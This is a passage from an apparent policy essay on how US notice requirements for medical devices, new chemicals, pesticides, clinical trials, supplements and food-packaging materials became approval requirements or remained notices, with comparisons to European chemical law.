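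This made the FDA's silence less valuable to a company than it had been under the 1938 drug law. A drug application took legal effect after sixty days, but a device company that had waited ninety days had only met its duty to report. The Institute of Medicine explains that the company was then free to launch on the ninety-first day, and MD+DI, a trade magazine, describes a device that went on sale that day, five days before the FDA sent its objection. But if such a device was not in fact equivalent, it was an unapproved Class III device, which the Act classed as adulterated, and the FDA could go to court to have it seized.

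### How the notice became an application

In the early years a notice consisted of a few pages describing the new device and the older one it resembled, according to MD+DI's *FDA Regulatory Programs*. By 1986 the FDA had turned this comparison into a scientific test, set out in the FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*. Reviewers first asked whether the new device had the same intended use as the older one. If not, it was not equivalent. If the use and the technology were both the same, it was. If the technology differed in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness, the device passed only if it met three conditions:

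- it raised the same type of safety and effectiveness questions as the older device;
- accepted scientific methods existed for answering them;
- the company's data showed that the device was no less safe or effective.

The guidance gives examples of how reviewers applied this test. Before 1976, electrocardiographs displayed the heart's electrical signals in analogue form, and some later ones displayed them digitally. The FDA found the digital machines equivalent because the question was still whether the display was accurate, and reviewers could answer it using bench tests. The agency reached the opposite conclusion about suction machines that some companies wanted to sell for removing body fat. Surgeons had long used similar machines to clear away blood and bone chips, but the FDA decided that removing fat was a different use, partly because removing large amounts might alter a patient's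 metabolism.

The notice requirement escalated informally. The statute still required only a report, but a company had to satisfy a reviewer to be sure its device was legal.

The FDA's workload, however, pushed it towards leniency. An official told Congress in 1987 that reviewing an approval application took 1,200 staff hours on average, while a 510(k) notice took about 20. The agency was receiving more than 5,000 notices and 100 approval applications a year. The Institute of Medicine calculated that moving one per cent of new products from notice to approval could have required 25 more employees. Congress had intended performance standards to be the main control on Class II devices, but the FDA estimated that each would take 40 staff-years, and it issued none between 1976 and 1990.

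Officials therefore interpreted "substantially equivalent" broadly. The House committee responsible for the 1976 Act had expected differences in materials, design or energy source to put a device in Class III, but the FDA accepted many such differences if the data were good enough. It also let companies compare a device with one that had itself entered the market through 510(k), so a chain of comparisons could link a computerised machine to a much simpler one from before 1976. Between 1977 and 1982, 1,007 Class III products reached the market through 510(k) and 128 through approval, according to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

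The FDA was making notice more demanding while making approval rarer. This escalated the bare duty to report in section 510(k), but it was closer to a relaxation of the 1976 Act as a whole, because many novel devices received a lighter review than Congress had planned.

### Why Congress changed the law in 1990

Committees and auditors criticised these arrangements throughout the 1980s. A House subcommittee titled its 1983 report *Medical Device Regulation: The FDA's Neglected Child*. That year, Congress's auditors warned that the FDA was checking risky new devices only for similarity to older ones, whose safety it had never assessed. In July 1990, the health department's inspector general found that reviewers did not verify companies' test data.

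The last push for the new law came from the scandal over the Björk-Shiley heart valve, one model of which could fracture inside the patient, often fatally. In February 1990 a House subcommittee published a report and held a hearing that attacked both the manufacturer and the FDA. The Institute of Medicine credits the hearing with setting "the final political stage" for the law. But the FDA had approved that model in 1979 under the full procedure for Class III devices, so the scandal was not evidence that the ninety-day notice had failed, just as thalidomide had not been evidence against the sixty-day rule for drugs.

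Most of the concern was about what happened after a device went on sale, so the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries, let the FDA order recalls, and required manufacturers to monitor certain implants.

The FDA itself had asked for the change to 510(k). By 1989 officials feared that a court would reject their broad interpretation of equivalence and force many devices into the approval procedure, so they wanted Congress to write that interpretation into law. Congress did so in *Public Law 101-629* (1990), under which a device counts as substantially equivalent only if the Secretary "by order has found" that it meets the test.

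Those words also meant that a company could no longer sell a device just because the FDA had not responded. Without an order, a device is not legally equivalent, so it remains in Class III and cannot be sold without approval. Congress made this change by adding a definition elsewhere in the Act, and the duty in section 510(k) still reads like a duty to report. FDA's *Medical devices*, a later rule, states that companies may not market a new device under 510(k) unless they receive an equivalence order or the FDA reclassifies the device.

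This was a formal escalation, but it also protected the lighter route by giving officials a secure legal basis for keeping devices out of the approval procedure. In return, companies lost the right to launch without an answer. That right had probably let few devices onto the market against officials' wishes, since MD+DI mentions only "a couple of close calls".

### Refusals and delays after 1990

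The share of notices that the FDA refused hardly changed. According to figures compiled by the Institute of Medicine, officials found 1.7 per cent of 19,431 notices not equivalent between 1976 and 1982, and 1.9 per cent of 49,319 in the fiscal years 1989 to 1996. These rates understate the FDA's influence. In the later period, about 22 per cent of notices were still open or had ended in another way, for instance because the company withdrew the notice or didn't answer questions in time. Some of these devices would probably have failed the test.

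Waiting times changed much more, with the median review rising from just under 90 days in fiscal 1991 to 230 days in 1993. Under the old default, a company that had received no answer after 90 days could have launched its device at its own legal risk, but now it had to wait. Higher standards probably caused part of the delay, as the share of notices for which the FDA requested clinical data rose from 5 to 15 per cent in the early 1990s. Staffing mattered too, and the median fell back to about 90 days as the 510(k) programme grew from between 120 and 140 staff in the early 1990s to 211 in 1996.

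### The exemptions of 1997

Republicans, who were more sympathetic to the industry's complaints, won control of Congress in 1994. Three years later, Congress exempted Class I devices from 510(k) unless they were important for preventing harm to health or carried an unreasonable risk. It also told the FDA to list the types of Class II device that no longer needed a notice. The FDA had already begun to exempt some devices itself, for example in *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification for Certain Classified Devices* (1994). In 2017, under a later statute, it exempted about a thousand more types of Class II device.

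The 1997 law also reversed an informal escalation. Officials had been withholding clearance when inspectors found problems at a company's factory, even problems unrelated to whether the device was equivalent. Congress prohibited this unless the problem was likely to create a serious risk to health. It also told officials to request only the information they needed to decide on equivalence, and to consider the least burdensome way for a company to prove it.

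### The gap between clearance and approval

The estimates of 1,200 and 20 hours became well known through the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed, probably because of a defect in the lead that carried its signal to her heart. Medtronic had notified the FDA of the lead in October 1982, and the agency had found it equivalent to older leads on 30 November. The company argued that federal device law prevented Lohr from suing under state law, but the Court let her case proceed, partly because the FDA had only compared the lead with older ones and never decided that it was safe.

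In 2008 the Court ruled the other way on a device with full approval. Clearance therefore lets a company sell its device, but gives the company much less protection from lawsuits than approval does.

The FDA told the Institute of Medicine that the two estimates of review time, which came from the 1987 testimony, were no longer accurate. Judging by the fees, the gap seems to have narrowed but is still wide. In 2002, according to the Institute, Congress estimated that reviewing a 510(k) took 1.75 per cent of the effort of reviewing an approval application. For the year to September 2026, the FDA's standard fee for a 510(k) was $26,067, or 4.5 per cent of the $579,272 fee for an approval application.

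Researchers disagree about whether the lighter review lets more dangerous devices through. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in the FDA's most serious category, which covers faults that could cause grave injury or death. Eighty of the devices (71 per cent) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19 per cent) through approval. Most of the others had been exempt from review. They concluded that the FDA should subject more high-risk devices to the approval procedure.

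Critics replied that these shares are a poor guide to the risk of any one device, because far more devices come through 510(k) than through approval. In the 1980s there were 55 notices for every approval application, according to an article the U.S. Supreme Court cited. If the ratio was similar two decades later, a cleared device was much less likely to be recalled than an approved one. Ralph Hall, a law professor, calculated that more than 99 per cent of 510(k) submissions had led to no recall of this kind. He also found that over half of the recalls involved problems that arose after launch, such as manufacturing mistakes, which a stricter review might have missed.

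The critics are right about the arithmetic, but a low recall rate is also weak evidence that clearance works, because many cleared devices are far less dangerous than a heart valve. A better test would compare devices of similar risk that had taken different routes to market. The recall study does support the narrower conclusion that the FDA was using 510(k) to clear devices whose failure could kill.

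### The advice to replace 510(k)

The Institute of Medicine published its review in July 2011, a few months after the recall study. Its committee objected that the FDA was comparing new devices with older ones, many of which nobody had ever assessed for safety and effectiveness. If the FDA had cleared a device by mistake, it generally had to clear later devices equivalent to it. The committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a reliable check on safety and effectiveness, and advised the government to replace it with a system combining review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. The committee did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe, and it left the design of the new system to others.

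The FDA rejected the main recommendation at once. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said that 510(k) should not be eliminated, and the industry's trade association agreed. Only Congress could replace the test, and the committee had given Congress neither a finished alternative nor proof of widespread harm. Companies were also complaining that reviews were too slow, just as Congress was preparing to renew the fees that helped fund them. The 2012 law renewing the fees kept 510(k) and made it easier for novel devices of low or moderate risk to avoid the approval procedure.

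The 2012 law also simplified the process for moving a type of device into a stricter class. In 2016, after many reports of injuries, the FDA began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal hip implants and for surgical mesh used to treat vaginal prolapse. Companies had previously sold both through 510(k). The requirement for these products had therefore moved from notice to clearance to full approval, while the general rule for devices stayed the same.

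### Laboratory tests and the position in 2026

A recent attempt to regulate laboratory-developed tests as devices failed in court. These are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs and carries out itself. The FDA had long claimed this power but had mostly chosen not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in the device requirements over four years, starting with duties such as incident reporting and ending with review before sale.

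On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, holding that these tests were professional services, not devices. Judges in the 1960s, by contrast, had let the FDA extend its control by classifying a nylon loop as a drug. The FDA did not appeal the 2025 ruling, and that September it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

For devices that still need a 510(k), the 1990 rule remains in force in December 2026. A company must file at least ninety days before it plans to start selling, and it cannot sell until the FDA issues an order. The agency has continued to narrow what it reviews, and guidance it published in January 2026 leaves more wellness products and more software that advises doctors outside device review. The current device fee programme expires at the end of September 2027, and the bill to renew it will give Congress its next obvious opportunity to change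 510(k).

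## How did notice for new chemicals become a required decision?

In October 1976, less than five months after the device amendments, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Companies had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about a new industrial chemical ninety days before making it, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. That default lasted until 22 June 2016, when the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act became law. Since then, companies have had to wait for the EPA to reach a finding on a new chemical's risks before making it. The change was as clear a formal escalation as the drug law of 1962, but no single disaster explains it, and the chemical industry helped negotiate it.

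### Ninety days and no required tests

A premanufacture notice covered the chemical's identity, planned uses, expected volume and likely exposure, along with any test results the company already had. Companies did not have to run new tests, and GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that they generally didn't. EPA scientists instead predicted a chemical's toxicity from models that compared it with similar molecules. The EPA believed these models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. GAO was less confident, and pointed out that a company could increase production after the review without telling anyone, unless the EPA had issued a special rule for that chemical.

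The EPA could hold a chemical, but the process, set out in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), was difficult. Officials had to find both that they had too little information about the chemical and that it might present an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in large amounts. They then had to propose an order at least 45 days before the notice period ended. If the company filed specific objections within 30 days, the order did not take effect, and the EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction unless the objections persuaded it not to. Officials could extend the notice period from 90 days to at most 180. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, officials could refuse a product for lack of information alone.

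The EPA "dropped" about 80 per cent of notices from further review and let the chemicals go to market, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The totals in its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* suggest an even higher share. Companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices between 1979 and June 2016. The EPA and the company agreed on an order in 1,729 cases, and companies withdrew 2,082 notices when they saw that the agency was about to act. In another 1,557 cases the EPA issued only a "significant new use rule", which lets the planned use go ahead but requires a fresh notice for certain other uses. Together these cases make up about 13 per cent of the notices filed.

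The share rose towards the end of the period. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, the number of actions of the same three kinds was about 35 per cent of the number of notices filed, although some of those actions must have concerned older notices. Most of the increase came from new use rules, the mildest of the three.

### From silence to a required finding

The Lautenberg Act kept the ninety-day notice and still does not require a company to test a chemical before filing. But the EPA must now make one of five findings, each with a fixed consequence.

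| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start at once |
| There is too little information to evaluate it | The EPA must issue an order that bans or limits it |
| It may present an unreasonable risk | The same |
| Production and exposure will be substantial | The same |
| It presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must restrict or ban it |

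An order can keep the chemical off the market or let the company start under conditions, such as a cap on volume or a duty to run tests later. A company's objection no longer stops an order from taking effect, and officials cannot consider economic costs when they judge the risk.

One of the largest changes was to what the EPA must show. The old text required it to show insufficient information "and" either possible risk or substantial exposure. The U.S. Code (2016) has "or" in place of "and", so insufficient information is now enough by itself. A company that files without test data may therefore have to produce some, even though the Act does not require any at the start.

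If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay. The EPA must still make a decision, and the company may not manufacture the chemical in the meantime.

### An organic salt under both laws

One chemical that went through both systems is known publicly only as an "organic salt" (case P-14-0482) because its maker claimed the details as confidential. EPA staff discussed it on 5 May 2014. According to EPA's *Premanufacture Notices (PMNs) and Significant New Use Notices (SNUNs) Table*, they saw possible risks to workers and the environment and recommended an order.

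Even with the longest extension the Act allowed, the notice period would have ended by early November 2014. The case was still open in June 2016, presumably because the company had agreed to suspend the review while it negotiated. Dozens of other notices in the table were in the same position, some since 2009. A company that refused to suspend could have challenged the EPA to propose an order and defend it in court, but few companies would want to launch a product that way. Suspensions worked much like the FDA's "incomplete" letters, except that the EPA needed the company's consent.

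On 22 June 2016 the new Act restarted the review, and the company could no longer let the time run out. The company later changed the planned volume and uses of the salt. The EPA cleared the salt on 15 April 2019, almost three years after the restart, in its *TSCA Section 5(a)(3) Determination for Premanufacture Notice (PMN) P-14-0482* (2019).

This document shows what a required finding involves. The EPA identified possible harm to the nervous system and to unborn children. It calculated that a dose that had caused no such harm in an animal study was 29 times the amount workers might absorb through their skin. The agency normally wants this margin to be at least 100. It cleared the salt anyway, because it expected employers to provide suitable gloves and workers to wear them. It proposed a new use rule to cover other foreseeable uses. The company faced fewer restrictions than the staff had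 recommended under the old law, though the company had also changed its plans.

Other cases took much less time or much more. The EPA cleared one chemical 24 days after the restart. Acetoacetylated glycerin, which had also been pending under the old law, waited almost nine years. On 6 May 2025, the EPA found it unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, according to the agency's *Chemicals Determined Not Likely to Present an Unreasonable Risk*.

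### Reform without a single disaster

Most of the pressure for reform concerned chemicals already on the market, which the notice duty did not cover. About 62,000 were in use when reviews began in 1979, and by 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of them. To restrict an existing chemical, the agency had to show that the risk was unreasonable and that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy.

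In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a known cause of cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, holding that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives. The EPA then largely stopped trying to ban chemicals under the Act, since it was hard to see what the Act could ban if not asbestos. The ruling did much to persuade reformers that the Act had failed, but it did not concern premanufacture notices, and it cannot explain why Congress waited another 25 years to change the Act.

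The nearest thing to a disaster came in January 2014, when a tank beside the Elk River in West Virginia leaked a chemical used to clean coal. Officials told about 300,000 people not to drink or wash with their tap water, and could find very little information on how toxic the chemical was. The spill made the case for reform vivid, but eight months before it, Senators Frank Lautenberg and David Vitter had introduced the bipartisan bill that led to the 2016 Act. The chemical was also one of the 62,000 that had never needed a notice, so a stricter review of new chemicals would not have covered it.

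State laws probably mattered more, because they changed what the industry wanted. With the federal system stalled, Maine and Washington passed laws on chemicals in children's products in 2008, and several states banned particular flame retardants or the use of bisphenol A in baby bottles. Manufacturers selling nationwide faced a growing number of different rules. They could escape these if Congress preempted, or overrode, state law, but Democrats were unlikely to agree to that without a stronger EPA. AI developers have also sought preemption of state laws.

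The 2016 Act contained such a bargain. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026), states generally cannot restrict a chemical while the EPA is evaluating its risks, or after the agency has found that it poses no unreasonable risk. Many older state measures survived. *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, describes years of negotiation among legislators, companies, environmental groups and unions. The final bill passed the House by 403 votes to 12.

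The preemption companies gained mainly concerned existing chemicals. Clearing a new chemical does not by itself stop a state from restricting it later. Companies therefore accepted a required decision on new chemicals as part of a larger package that benefited them mostly in other ways.

European law made that package easier to accept. From 2008, American exporters had to supply safety data on many of the chemicals they sold in Europe, which reduced the extra cost of supplying data at home.

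Critics did object to the notice system itself. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that the EPA treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. But this was an objection to the law's design, and it wasn't prompted by a famous case of a harmful new chemical getting past the EPA's review.

The old duty made the new rule easier to write. The EPA already had a notice form, a staff of reviewers and 37 years of files. Under the old system it recorded its conclusions internally, and for companies "no news is good news", as the law firm Wiley put it in *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*. Congress could turn the notice system into an approval system by making the conclusion compulsory. This is some evidence that notice leads to approval, but the motive for reopening the Act came from other parts of it.

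### Late answers and fewer notices

The new law immediately caused a backlog. The EPA restarted all 334 reviews then in progress, according to Wiley. The EPA reported that the number of cases under review, normally about 300, had grown to about 600 by January 2017. It was still 564 on 1 April 2025, including 137 applications for exemptions, although about a quarter of the total were waiting for the company to act rather than the agency.

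GAO reported in January 2025 that the EPA typically finished reviewing new chemicals within the initial ninety days less than 10 per cent of the time. Most new chemicals therefore reach the deadline without a decision, which is the situation where notice and approval lead to different outcomes. If the 1976 default still applied, companies could legally have started making most of these chemicals at day ninety. This comparison overstates the effect a little, because officials working under the old default would have hurried the cases that worried them or persuaded the companies to wait.

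The EPA blamed a lack of resources when GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* criticised its missed deadlines in 2023. The number of decisions it must make each year has risen by about 60 per cent. The agency says it used to decide a fifth of cases, which would be about 130 of the 640 or so notices that companies filed each year in the fiscal years 2010 to 2015. It must now decide every case, but companies filed only about 210 notices a year from 2019 to 2024. The agency's claim that its workload grew about fivefold assumes that filings stayed level. Each decision may well take longer, though, since the EPA now has to consider every use it can reasonably foresee.

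The fall in notices might mean that the stricter law discourages new chemicals. *New Chemicals Under New TSCA*, written by lawyers and consultants for Bloomberg Law, found that the share of notified chemicals that companies went on to manufacture had dropped from roughly 50 to around 20 per cent, and blamed the new process. However, some of the chemicals counted may still have been waiting for a decision. The fee for a notice also rose from at most $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, and notices fell from 413 to 202 in the following year. Some companies had probably filed early to avoid the higher fee, but the number never recovered.

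The Environmental Defense Fund's *The TSCA new chemicals mess* blames the industry for the delays. It argues that the EPA had nearly cleared the first backlog by 2017, and that the number of cases rose again because companies kept demanding changes to how the agency made decisions. Both sides have an interest in their version, and neither separates the effect of the law from that of staffing.

Outright refusals are rare. The EPA had completed 2,267 notices under the new law by April 2025, with the following results:

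- 34 per cent of the chemicals could go to market without restrictions;
- 44 per cent could go to market under restrictions;
- companies withdrew 21 per cent of the notices;
- the EPA blocked 1 per cent, or 23 cases, at least until the company produced more information.

In March 2024 a federal appeals court overturned nine of those 23 orders. It was the same court that had rejected the asbestos ban.

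The duty to decide also leaves officials a lot of discretion, and results changed sharply from year to year under the same statute. Unrestricted clearances made up 16 per cent of completed cases in 2018, 66 per cent in 2019 and 14 per cent in 2023. In 2019 the first Trump administration cleared chemicals the way it cleared the organic salt, by assuming that workers would wear gloves and covering other uses with a separate rule. The Biden administration announced in March 2021 that it would stop both practices and put protections into binding orders.

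### Exemptions and the bills of 2026

More than half of the applications the EPA receives each year are requests for exemptions from the full notice, mostly for chemicals made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. This exemption route is much older than the Lautenberg Act, and it long kept the 1976 default, under which a company could start if it heard nothing within the review period, in this case 30 days. In December 2024, eight years after Congress passed the Act, the EPA removed this last part of the default by changing its regulations to require its approval first. It also closed the route to some long-lasting toxic chemicals and to PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in non-stick and waterproof products.

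Pressure to loosen the reviews was already building. Congress held several hearings on the Act in 2025 and 2026, partly because the EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire at the end of September 2026. House Republicans published a draft bill in January 2026. Borst (2026) reported in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* that the bill would make it harder for the EPA to take extra time over new chemicals. It would also speed up decisions on chemicals that certain other countries had already cleared, and limit reviews to the uses that the company had named. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the public-health scientist Tracey Woodruff told a House hearing that this limit would make harmful exposures harder to find, and that the EPA had approved the "overwhelming" majority of new chemicals anyway.

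A Senate draft followed in February. It focused on new chemicals and would extend the EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). The overhaul was still a proposal in August, when more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Democrats, who were sceptical of the drafts, won both houses in November, which will make such changes harder to pass from January 2027.

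As their supporters and critics describe them, these proposals would relax the review by limiting what officials may consider and how long they may take. The dispute is mainly over how quickly and on what grounds the EPA should decide, and much less over whether it should have to decide.

### Pesticides registered under protest

Congress had taken a similar step half a century earlier for pesticides, which TSCA does not cover. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 required makers to register a product with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. Unlike a licensing authority, the department could not refuse. If officials thought a product was unsafe or its label false, they told the company what to correct. If the company insisted, the department had to register the product "under protest". The company could then sell it, but faced heavier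 penalties if the government later proved in court that the product broke the law.

The 1947 scheme was therefore a notification duty under which the department could warn a seller but not delay the sale. A seller who went ahead despite an objection faced more serious consequences if the department turned out to be right.

Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* made pesticides a national controversy in 1962. The following year, President Kennedy's science advisers recommended ending registration under protest, and Congress abolished it in May 1964. From then on, the department could refuse to register a product and keep it off the market while the company contested the refusal. This was a formal escalation after 17 years. As in the drug case, public alarm about the products was decisive, though the alarm was mostly about widely used pesticides such as DDT, which had not needed the protest procedure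 to reach the market.

### European notice and REACH

European countries agreed on a notice rule for new chemicals in 1979, and it applied from 1981. Unlike the American rule, it required companies to submit a basic set of test results. A company had to wait 45 days, or 60 under a 1992 amendment, and could then sell the chemical unless the authorities had objected. Companies had to give notice of new chemicals at volumes as low as 10 kilograms a year, but about 100,000 chemicals already on the market were exempt. This gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals instead of developing new ones.

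In December 2006 the European Union replaced this system with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. REACH made the procedure before sale less demanding for most new chemicals, although its slogan, "no data, no market", sounds as if every chemical needs approval.

| | Notice, as amended in 1992 | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest yearly amount covered | 10 kg, with fewer tests below one tonne | One tonne |
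| Chemicals already on the market | Exempt from notice | Companies had to register them in stages by 2018 |
| Wait before sale of a new chemical | 60 days, or 30 for small amounts | Three weeks |
| Check before sale | Whether the file met the legal requirements | Whether the file is complete |
| If officials are silent | The company may sell | The company may sell |
| Most dangerous chemicals | Officials could restrict them | Officials can restrict them, and listed ones need authorisation for each use |

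REACH is stricter than the old notice rule because it covers more chemicals and makes companies do more of the work. Companies had to produce data on tens of thousands of old chemicals, a task that had previously fallen largely to governments, and an unregistered chemical cannot be sold. But the European Chemicals Agency does not judge whether a chemical is safe, or whether the tests are sound, before the chemical is sold. It checks the quality of only some files, usually after the chemical is on the market.

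Authorisation is the one part of REACH that works like a licence. The European Commission lists chemicals of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer, and sets a date after which nobody may use them without its permission. By 2022 the list had only 59 entries, compared with more than 20,000 registered chemicals. A company that applies at least 18 months before the date may keep using the chemical after it passes, until the Commission decides.

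## Where did notice stay notice, or replace approval?

Notice duties turned into approval for drugs, medical devices and chemicals, so these are natural examples for anyone arguing that notice escalates. But examples chosen because notice escalated can't show how often it does. Suppose legislators had created forty notice duties and later turned four of them into approval. Someone who studied only those four would find escalation every time. They might also find a scandal before each change and blame the scandals, without learning how many of the other thirty-six had stayed notice duties after a scandal. Social scientists call choosing cases by the outcome they are trying to explain "selecting on the dependent variable".

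In the seven American regimes in the table, notice either stayed notice or replaced approval. These regimes were also hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of escalation either. But they show that escalation is not inevitable, even at the FDA, which runs four of them.

| Regime | If officials are silent | How officials can stop the activity | What tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The trial may start after 30 days | An FDA order, called a clinical hold | Deaths in trials in 1993 and 1999 |
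| New dietary ingredients (1994) | Sale may start after 75 days | The government must prove a breach of safety law | Ephedra deaths |
| Food-contact materials (1997) | The notice takes effect after 120 days | The FDA objects that the company has not shown safety | PFAS in packaging |
| Ingredients "generally recognised as safe" | Sale may start at once, even without notice | The FDA treats the ingredient as an unapproved additive | Caffeinated alcohol, tara flour |
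| Mergers (1976) | The deal may close after 30 days | A demand for more information, then a court order | Facebook's purchase of Instagram |
| Recombinant DNA research (1976) | Many experiments may start at once | The local safety committee, or loss of federal funding | A researcher's unauthorised tests on patients |
| Field trials of engineered crops (1993) | Unclear, since the rule promised an answer | Officials refuse the notice and require a permit | Experimental rice and wheat found outside trials |

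### Clinical trials

In 1962, Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug, but only to notify the agency before testing one on people. The sponsor of a trial, often a drug company, files an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Congress wrote this rule into the statute in 1997, in the same law that exempted most Class I medical devices from notice.

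The FDA can hold a trial if it would expose patients to an unreasonable risk, or if the file contains too little information to judge the risk. A hold reverses the default, because the trial stays stopped until the FDA allows it to proceed. When the agency revised its rules in 1987, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* defended immediate holds on the ground that reviewers had so little time to decide.

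In 1993 five patients died in a government trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis drug that damaged their livers. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and the FDA then stopped the university institute's other gene-therapy trials. The thirty-day default stayed in place after both cases. Officials already had the power to stop a dangerous trial, so an approval rule would have added little. A local ethics committee must also approve each trial, and a drug needs the FDA's approval before anyone can sell it.

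The data on holds suggest that this notice works much like approval. The FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications in fiscal 2013 and put 125 of them (9 per cent) on hold within thirty days. More than half of those became active within a year. Unfamiliar products fare worse. About a quarter of 739 applications to test plant-based drugs up to 2020 ended their first review in a hold or a withdrawal, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* counted 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal 2022, up from 234 in 2018, though these totals include trials already under way.

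The number of holds also understates the FDA's influence, because the agency's procedure is to try to settle a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. A *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society said the agency "must sign off" before a company can test a drug on people. The law doesn't require this, but it is a fair description of practice, since officials aim to review every application within thirty days and so are seldom silent. The deadline is all that remains of the notice rule in practice. An FDA reviewer who wants more time needs a ground for a hold, whereas the EPA can keep a new chemical off the market simply by not finishing its review.

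Much of the waiting comes before the thirty days begin. In April 2026 Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, said that an American company waited about 380 days on average from its first pre-filing request to the agency until the go-ahead for a trial. The figure for China was 220 days, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, blames the slow start of American trials on unclear and excessive expectations about what an application must contain, especially on manufacturing, rather than on the formal review. If that is right, the notice requirement has escalated informally, through what companies are expected to include in the application, while the default has stayed the same.

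The government is now trying to speed trials up. According to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the FDA would read parts of an application as the sponsor finishes them under a pilot, but the thirty days would still start only when the application was complete. The health department's roadmap, *Operation TrialBlazer*, cites Australia, where a notification system lets trials begin less than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final plan. Australia's regulator can accept notice alone partly because an ethics committee has already approved the trial.

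### Supplements and ephedra

In the early 1990s the FDA tried to control some dietary supplements by classifying their ingredients as food additives, which need approval. Two federal appeals courts rejected this in 1993 in cases about blackcurrant oil capsules. The next year, after a large campaign by supplement makers and their customers, Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act. A company must now give the FDA 75 days' notice of any ingredient not sold as a supplement before 15 October 1994, and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe.

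The FDA can reply that the evidence is inadequate, but its letter does not itself prohibit the sale. To remove a supplement, the government must prove under the Act that it breaks the law, for instance because it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk". Companies can also avoid giving notice by using an ingredient already in the food supply, which generally does not need one. In 2022 the FDA proposed a temporary amnesty for companies that had sold new ingredients without notifying it, which suggests that many had.

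Ephedra was the hardest test of this law. People took the herbal stimulant to lose weight or improve athletic performance, and doctors linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA proposed dose limits in 1997 but withdrew most of them in 2000 after criticism of its evidence. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. The FDA banned ephedra supplements a year later, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 2006.

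In 2006 Congress passed a law that made companies report serious harm from supplements. It did not require approval, although by the standards of the drug and device cases there was a strong case for it. One reason is that ephedra had been on sale before 1994 and had never needed a notice, so its harms did not show that the notice rule had failed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because thalidomide had not exposed a failure of the sixty-day rule either, and Congress still went on to require approval for drugs. The supplement industry also had loyal customers who saw regulation as a threat to products they used every day. Once the courts had upheld the ephedra ban, opponents of a new law could argue that the old one worked, although the FDA had taken about seven years to use it.

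### From petition to notice for packaging

Packaging can leak small amounts of chemicals into food. Under a 1958 law, the maker of a new material that did this generally had to petition the FDA and wait for a regulation permitting it. Petitions could take years, even when the amounts were tiny. In 1997 Congress replaced most of these petitions with a notice that takes effect after 120 days unless the FDA objects. The programme began in 2000.

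This formally relaxed the rules, because the company could now proceed if the FDA did not object. But Congress left the burden of proof on the company, so the FDA can object merely because the company has not shown the material to be safe. That probably explains why consumer groups tolerated the change and why it has lasted. Officials could no longer delay a decision indefinitely, but they did not have to accept weaker evidence.

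The arrangement was later tested by concern over PFAS, which companies had used to make paper packaging resist grease. The FDA first persuaded manufacturers to stop selling PFAS for this purpose. In January 2025 it declared 35 of the old notices no longer effective, but it kept the notice route open.

### Ingredients that companies judge safe themselves

The 1958 law also exempted ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Congress had familiar ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind, but companies have used the exemption for many new substances. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) explains that for nearly 70 years, a company has been able to decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS and sell it without telling the FDA. Many companies notify the agency anyway, because a letter in which the FDA says it has "no questions" reassures customers.

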